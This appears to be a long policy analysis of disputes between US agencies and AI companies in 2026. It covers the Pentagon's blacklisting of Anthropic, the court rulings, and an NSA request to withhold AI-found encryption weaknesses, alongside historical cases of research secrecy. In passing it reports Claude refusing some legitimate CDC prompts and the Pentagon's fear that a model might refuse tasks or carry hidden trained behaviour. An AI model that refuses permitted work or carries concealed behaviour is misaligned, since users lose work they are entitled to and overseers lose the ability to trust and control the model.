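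Clearer criteria would not solve the problems caused by restricting access by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer who builds Fable 5 into an office tool that sends it requests automatically would also have to know which of its own employees are foreign. The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the flaw.

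The NSA's American staff lost access to Mythos 5, though Lutnick's letter did not forbid them to use it, because Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the model off for everyone. NSA teams that protect classified networks lost one of their best tools, while a foreign spy could still download Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could find the same weaknesses as Fable 5. The department could have reduced the damage by giving Anthropic a few days to separate its government customers from the rest, if it judged that the flaw could wait that long.

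## Contracts, blacklisting and the dispute over military use

Commerce officials used export law to limit who could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's dispute with the company was over Anthropic's own restrictions on what the military could do with Claude, which the Pentagon wanted removed. As a customer, the Pentagon could bargain over the contract, run the model on its own closed networks, and threaten to exclude a supplier that refused its terms.

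Much of the evidence comes from the lawsuits that followed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts and quotes emails, memos and posts from both sides. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, and another court later disagreed with her about the officials' motives, so the documents she quotes are more reliable evidence than her conclusions about them.

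### What the Pentagon bought

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects.

Customers also had to accept a usage policy, which listed prohibited uses of the model. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets without human control.

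A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident still supports part of the Pentagon's case, because similar refusals could be dangerous in combat.

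### Limits that the developer cannot check

When an ordinary customer uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic can detect a harmful request and sometimes block it. According to undisputed evidence in Lin's order, once the model is installed on a classified network, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

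Only the Pentagon can check whether it is following Anthropic's usage policy. If an analyst asked Claude Gov to match the location records of millions of Americans with their social media posts, and the model complied, Anthropic would not know unless someone with access told it, which may be a crime.

Questioning military use can also be risky for a company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during military operations. He later explained that he was referring to a comment an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk.

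### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

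Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to study the movements of a whole population, but AI models could do much of that work. A contract for all lawful uses would permit this analysis if the government's lawyers considered it legal.

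Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about who should rule them out. Fortune (2026) pointed out that they may also have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon had paired its compromise wording with "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

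Michael objected on practical grounds. He says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, an officer under attack might have to wait for the company's permission to use a tool. This is a good argument against granting exceptions by telephone, but not against a fixed limit that both sides have agreed in advance. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military operations.

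### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

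Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to require AI companies to report on their most powerful models.

Whether the Act could force Anthropic to remove its limits is less clear. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was not a product it sold. The government could have replied that it wanted the same software under a contract with two sentences deleted. That reply would be weaker if Anthropic had to retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided the question.

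Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. On 26 February he announced that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand, Fortune (2026) reported.

### The orders of 27 February

Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights.

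A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic, in which it invests, and the Pentagon, which buys its computing services.

The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. It barred the company from supplying certain Pentagon systems, directly or through another contractor. Michael had given the reasons in a memo of 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, objected to its contract terms, and said it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

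On the morning of 4 March, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military computers open to attack. A foreign agent might hide a spying device in a server before the Pentagon bought it. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

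The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to federal agencies generally. The legal blog Notice & Comment calls it "rarely used". The 2018 law also defines the risk more broadly. It refers to "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, while the 2010 law refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

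Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results differed.

| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
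| Early December 2026 | Blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### The ruling in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, a summary for government contractors. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she permanently blocked the designation under the 2010 law.

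Lin held first that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had written a memo treating its dealings with the press as evidence of risk. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk.

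She also held that officials should have let Anthropic respond before blacklisting it. The company could easily have corrected Michael's claim that it might disable Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer defended that claim. Anthropic's lack of access to classified networks therefore helped it in court, but also prevents it from enforcing its usage policy.

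Finally, she found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The government still argued that Anthropic could train hidden behaviour into its next model. This is possible in principle, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do. But other companies could do the same with their models, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. Lin noted that officials had no evidence Anthropic planned sabotage.

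She also thought the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. This is less convincing, because an official could sensibly trust a model to look for software flaws, where a person checks each result, and still not trust it in a weapon. The "very close" email is better evidence, since Michael was negotiating over the same military use that his memo had called an unacceptable threat.

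### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supplies during an active conflict.

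On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

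The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which describes Anthropic's later petition. The majority also excused the Pentagon for not hearing from Anthropic first, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an apparent repost of an ABC News story.

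Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. Under the majority's reading, a company that sold the army a truck with a fixed top speed might count as a supply-chain risk. Katsas could answer that Congress wrote "any person", and that a refusal in battle does the same damage whether the motive is noble or hostile.

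The different wording of the two laws can explain why one designation failed and the other survived, but not why the judges disagreed about free speech. Lin had accepted Anthropic's claim of retaliation, largely because of what Trump and Hegseth wrote on 27 February, but the Washington majority rejected it.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by all the active judges of the Washington court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

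In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using those products. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

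However, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos in April, while the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. It is unclear how officials reconciled this use with the designation. It suggests that the Pentagon could have judged Anthropic's products task by task, which makes a general exclusion harder to defend.

Civilian agencies also remain possible customers. By 1 December Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cyber security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

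### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or department policy required human control. Critics said these terms left too much room for surveillance. In early March, OpenAI said it had amended the agreement to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans.

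OpenAI described its limits more broadly in July. It said its contracts barred the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI's limits sound almost the same as Anthropic's, but the wording it published in February was weaker on weapons. If the Pentagon changed its policy on human control, OpenAI's limit would change with it. Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place until both sides agreed to remove it.

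OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI may see more of how the military uses its models than Anthropic could. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Lin's order, written when OpenAI had just taken over much of Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot check either company's account because the networks are classified.

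### Elected officials or the maker

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters elect the president and Congress and can remove them, but have no such control over Amodei. If each supplier added its own moral rules, commanders would have to remember which operations each model could be used for. A supplier might also tighten its rules during a war.

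Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claims only that a company may decline to supply its product for uses it considers unsafe or that Congress has not yet properly regulated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so the company's refusal could not have stopped the military from doing anything. The veto argument would be much stronger if only one company made a model good enough for the job.

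Anthropic also has a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. It knows a great deal about how Claude fails, and the Pentagon would be unwise to ignore its warning that the model is unreliable. However, the Pentagon can test that warning for itself, and the limit on weapons use should end if the model becomes reliable enough. Anthropic has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance Americans should accept. Its best argument for limiting surveillance is that Congress is slow, which supports a temporary limit.

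Secrecy weakens the protection offered by an "all lawful uses" clause, because government lawyers may decide in secret what is lawful. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of a surveillance law. The public found out in 2013, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme. Until then, an "all lawful uses" clause would have been little help, and Anthropic's clause might not have helped much either, since the company would not have known about the programme. A law passed by Congress and enforced by inspectors with security clearances would offer better protection than either contract. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

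Judge Lin said that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, but held that officials may not punish a company for criticising them. The Washington court held that the 2018 law allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier because of restrictions the supplier openly builds into its product. Neither court decided whether mass surveillance with AI would be legal, or whether the government could force Anthropic to remove its limits.

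## Asking researchers to hold back a result

An agency that cannot classify a company's research and has no contract to enforce can still ask the researchers to withhold their results, and it needs no statute to do so. Researchers who agree lose some credit and the chance for colleagues to check the work. They often have to rely on the agency's claim that the danger is real. In early December 2026, newspapers reported that the NSA had made such a request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

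### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, one of the most common methods, is safe as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number in a reasonable time. In RSA-2048, that number is 2,048 binary digits long. A mathematical shortcut could weaken a method everywhere at once, even where programmers had made no mistakes. A large quantum computer could also break RSA, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards to replace it.

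On 2 December the NSA announced that several frontier AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect some current encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agency called these findings, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

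The same day, the NSA published a calmer joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office. After consulting the companies, the three agencies had concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two texts are compatible, but the joint statement's wording would fit either a weakness that an attacker could use today against a few systems or one that will affect everybody in five years.

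The NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods it does not approve for government use, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely rely on. According to Matishak and Martin, it did not claim that anyone had broken these methods, and it suggested longer versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. This suggests that officials still trust RSA with long keys.

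Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the discovery to journalists on 3 December, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

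Organisations therefore know that some method has a problem, but not which one. A bank with thousands of systems to upgrade would like to start with the weakest. The technology companies that officials briefed have asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish summary of reports in the Financial Times and elsewhere. Meanwhile, cryptocurrency prices swung sharply. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that security experts had found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

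### The reported request

The evidence for the request comes from press reports. According to Lausson (2026), in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*, The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA apparently wanted to be involved in any further work. According to Sabah, the companies could either pause the research or confine it to small teams. Sabah also reported that the newspapers' sources said RSA-2048 was not at urgent risk. Nobody had officially confirmed the request by 4 December, according to Sabah.

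If the companies pause their research, they will find no more weaknesses, but rivals abroad may. If a small team continues the work alongside the NSA instead, the NSA will be among the first to learn what the team finds.

The NSA may want researchers to withhold the result to give defenders time, or so that it can use the weakness against foreign targets. Its public warning telling everyone to upgrade suggests that exploiting the weakness is not its only aim. But it could still exploit the weakness after issuing the warning, since many targets will take years to upgrade.

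Neither company has said what it would get in return. A place on a joint team might be valuable, and a company that found a dangerous result might well want to keep it quiet without being asked. But after the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the June export order and the staged release of GPT-5.6, both companies also have reasons to fear refusing, so their cooperation would be less voluntary than a tenured professor's.

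### Anthropic's lattice papers

Many people confused the secret discoveries with research that Anthropic had published two days before the warning. On 30 November the company released four papers on cryptography, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The papers included new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA to sign messages so that the recipient can tell who sent them. The security of both depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

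Unreleased Claude models found the attack, which is purely theoretical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. 2^1000 is already much larger than the commonly estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Lyubashevsky is not neutral, because IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, but Anthropic agreed that the attack was impractical. It wrote only that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

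An unnamed US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a secret discovery different from Anthropic's research, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Whitehouse said on the record that the two were "not in the same ballpark".

Before publishing the lattice papers, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers. The group then published its own assessment, and anyone can now check the mathematics. The decision to publish was easy, though, because nobody can carry out the attack the papers describe. A practical attack on a method in daily use would be much harder to publish safely.

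### Fission, 1939 to 1940

Scientists have also asked each other to withhold results. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. In January 1939 he learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, somebody might be able to build a bomb.

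On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons, and suggested that physicists might have to hold back such results. By mid-March two groups at Columbia University, one of them Szilard's, had detected the neutrons. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* to establish the date of discovery but asked the editor not to print them yet. Enrico Fermi, who led the other group, disliked the secrecy but went along with it.

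Joliot-Curie's team had also found the neutrons and reported them in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's allies cabled Paris to ask the team to withhold further results. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already covered related work. The Columbia groups then released their own papers. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produced, and two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

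Szilard could offer the French nothing in return except that he would hold back his own results too. He had no neutral person to whom both sides could send their results, and he could not assure Joliot-Curie that a third laboratory would not publish first. Publishing was not reckless by the standards of the time, since Joliot-Curie expected somebody else to print the result within weeks.

A second attempt in 1940 worked much better. By then Europe was at war, and Szilard had persuaded Fermi's group not to publish its measurement of how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, an important step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers on uranium, and the committee asked authors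 to delay publishing anything dangerous. Delayed papers kept their original submission dates, so authors did not lose credit for being first.

American physicists mostly complied. They could see the reason in the newspapers, and people they knew were judging the research papers. Germany had occupied Paris, so the French laboratory was no longer a competitor.

The silence may have hindered the German project. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite in 1941 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's unpublished figure would have contradicted him. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the Germans also knew something about impurities in graphite and had considered its cost.

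Withholding results can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for new articles on fission and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A company known for its mathematical results could send a similar signal if it suddenly stopped publishing on one kind of encryption.

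### The NSA and the academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1982

Until the 1970s, government agencies did most serious cryptography in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA the following year.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this work. Without mentioning his employer, he warned that presenting cryptography at its international meetings could violate arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry agreed, but researchers took the letter as a threat. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, while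 the graduate students who had worked on them stood beside him. The lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai of Seattle received one for a telephone scrambler that he and his partners wanted to sell cheaply. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, Nicolai went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders within about six months.

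The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he gave a public speech, which was very unusual for the head of the agency. He argued that open research could alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes, and he worried that it could also expose weaknesses in American codes. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a study group with NSA and academic members.

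In February 1981 the group proposed voluntary prepublication review. Authors would show papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing, and the NSA would explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. If they could not agree, a five-person committee would advise them, though the author could still ignore the advice. The NSA would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.

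Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He argued that the NSA had not shown that publication had done any harm, and that banks and other businesses needed strong public encryption. His argument about business looks very strong now, since internet commerce came to depend on the methods that academics published. His argument about harm is less decisive, because an agency may be unable to prove the damage without revealing which codes it can read.

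Some cryptographers submitted papers, but others ignored the scheme, and it never became normal practice. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists that they might face harsher laws if they did not accept voluntary review. Congress passed no such law for cryptography. The NSA had little to offer academics, and the field was growing quickly, with many researchers abroad.

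The NSA had more success with a company. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and business, worked out a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis and strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret, as the IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it.

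The IBM case is the closest precedent for the reported request of 2026, since in both the NSA wanted a company to keep a cryptographic weakness quiet. But IBM could protect its own cipher before anyone adopted it, while the methods affected in 2026 are already in use. Outsiders who did not know about the attack IBM had found also kept designing ciphers that were vulnerable to it.

A company that agrees to hold back a paper may still fail to keep it private. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. But copies had already gone to reviewers, one of whom passed the paper on, and the activist John Gilmore posted it on the internet.

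### GCHQ's own discovery

The NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, had discovered public-key encryption before the academics. James Ellis, who worked there, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that is essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman later published independently.

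Ellis, Cocks and Williamson were officials bound by secrecy law, so GCHQ did not have to ask them for silence. They kept the secret until the agency released it in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The secrecy had stopped being useful long before then, because the Stanford researchers had matched Williamson's result in less than three years and the MIT team had matched Cocks's in less than four.

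The academics found GCHQ's solution without knowing that one existed. Today's cryptographers have better tools and know from the NSA that there is something to find. It would be surprising if a similar discovery stayed secret longer in 2026. However, some mathematical problems remain unsolved for decades, and IBM's attack stayed secret for well over ten years.

### The influenza papers, 2011 to 2012

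The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

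The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. Its members, mostly outside scientists and other experts, could read the full text. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals and authors agreed to wait.

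*Science* and *Nature* wanted the government to create a system for sending the missing details to public health researchers who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Officials could not find a workable way to do this under export and freedom of information law. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

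The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new information. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not usually kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The members voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government still made Fouchier get an export licence before publishing. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

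Lasting only a few months did not make the request for silence a failure. The board gave people time to examine the danger, and the researchers had a real chance to persuade it to change its decision. They accepted the delay partly because other scientists had read their work and could explain their concerns.

Influenza researchers separately agreed in January 2012 to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, because governments needed longer to write safety rules. An end date in an agreement therefore does little to limit a pause unless somebody has to justify extending it.

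### What made researchers keep quiet

| Case | Who judged the danger | What would end the silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | The physicists themselves | Nothing agreed | Failed within about two months |
| Fission, from 1940 | A committee of physicists | The committee's consent | Mostly held |
| IBM's attack, 1974 | IBM and the NSA | Nothing agreed | Lasted about 16 years |
| Academic cryptography, 1981 | The NSA, with an advisory committee | The end of each review | Never became normal practice |
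| Influenza, 2011 | An outside advisory board | A second review | Both papers published within months |

#### How many people can make the discovery

A result stays secret longest when few other people are able to discover it. Several laboratories were racing Joliot-Curie, so he had no reason to wait, but in 1974 hardly anyone outside IBM and the agencies knew enough to find differential cryptanalysis.

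In 2026 it is uncertain how soon others could repeat the recent discoveries. Only a few companies have models as capable as the ones that made them. However, the NSA wrote that "companies" had disclosed "discoveries", and if two companies found the same weakness independently, others may soon find it too. Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery, so it is unclear whether more than one company found the same weakness. The NSA has no authority over Chinese laboratories, and its public warning gave cryptographers everywhere a reason to start looking.

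#### Whether researchers trust the agency

Breit's committee did well because physicists trusted other physicists, but the Meyer letter and the secrecy orders had damaged the NSA's reputation before Inman asked for cooperation. The agency lost more trust in 2013, when documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden led many cryptographers to conclude that it had planted a weakness in a standard method for generating random numbers. NIST withdrew the method the following year.

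OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies publicly supported the NSA's present guidance, WPXI reported, so they appear to trust its warning. They already favoured the upgrade, though, and gave up little by supporting it. Abandoning a whole line of research is a bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic has particular reason to wonder how the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, will use its work.

#### Whether the silence has an end

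Neither the agencies nor the companies have announced when the reported pause would end. It would most naturally end when the affected systems are repaired, but that could take most of a decade. Trump's June order on encryption gives agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, according to Matishak and Martin. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that Google recommends finishing by 2029. Under the assumptions of the earlier rediscovery calculation, a rival would very probably find the weakness before then.

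Whitehouse said that post-quantum methods already protect 70% of internet traffic in the UK, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He kept the British deadlines of 2031 and 2035. Holding back a result for some months could give browser makers and cloud companies time to protect much of the rest. It could not protect messages that a hostile state has already recorded and plans to read later, so a long delay would help their senders very little.

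#### Whether outsiders can check the claim

The influenza board had read the papers it asked the authors to cut. In 2026, Britain's NCSC also called the discovery valid, which is some evidence that the NSA is not exaggerating. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ and works closely with the NSA, so it is not an independent reviewer. The companies that officials briefed could object if the claim were baseless, although they do not have all the details either.

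The Cryptography Incident Review Group would be an obvious choice to confirm how serious the weakness is and set a date for reviewing the delay. Its members examined the lattice papers before publication, and a company could show them the secret result under a confidentiality agreement. They would probably not need security clearances, because the company owns the result.

The reported request meets few of these conditions. It would be easier to defend if the NSA asked the companies to withhold one dangerous result for a few months and let them continue their other cryptography research. The companies could then keep looking for weaknesses in the replacement methods before the internet depends on them.

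## Clearances, compartments and limits on people

If OpenAI or Anthropic let a small team continue its cryptography research alongside the NSA, the agency would probably want everyone on the team to hold a clearance. The company might still own the results, but officials would have a say in who joined the team, what each member could know and what they could publish afterwards.

### Getting a clearance

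An American researcher can get a security clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors her for a particular job. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel and relatives abroad. Investigators then check her records and interview people who know her. Some intelligence agencies also use a polygraph test, although a National Academies panel concluded in 2003 that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

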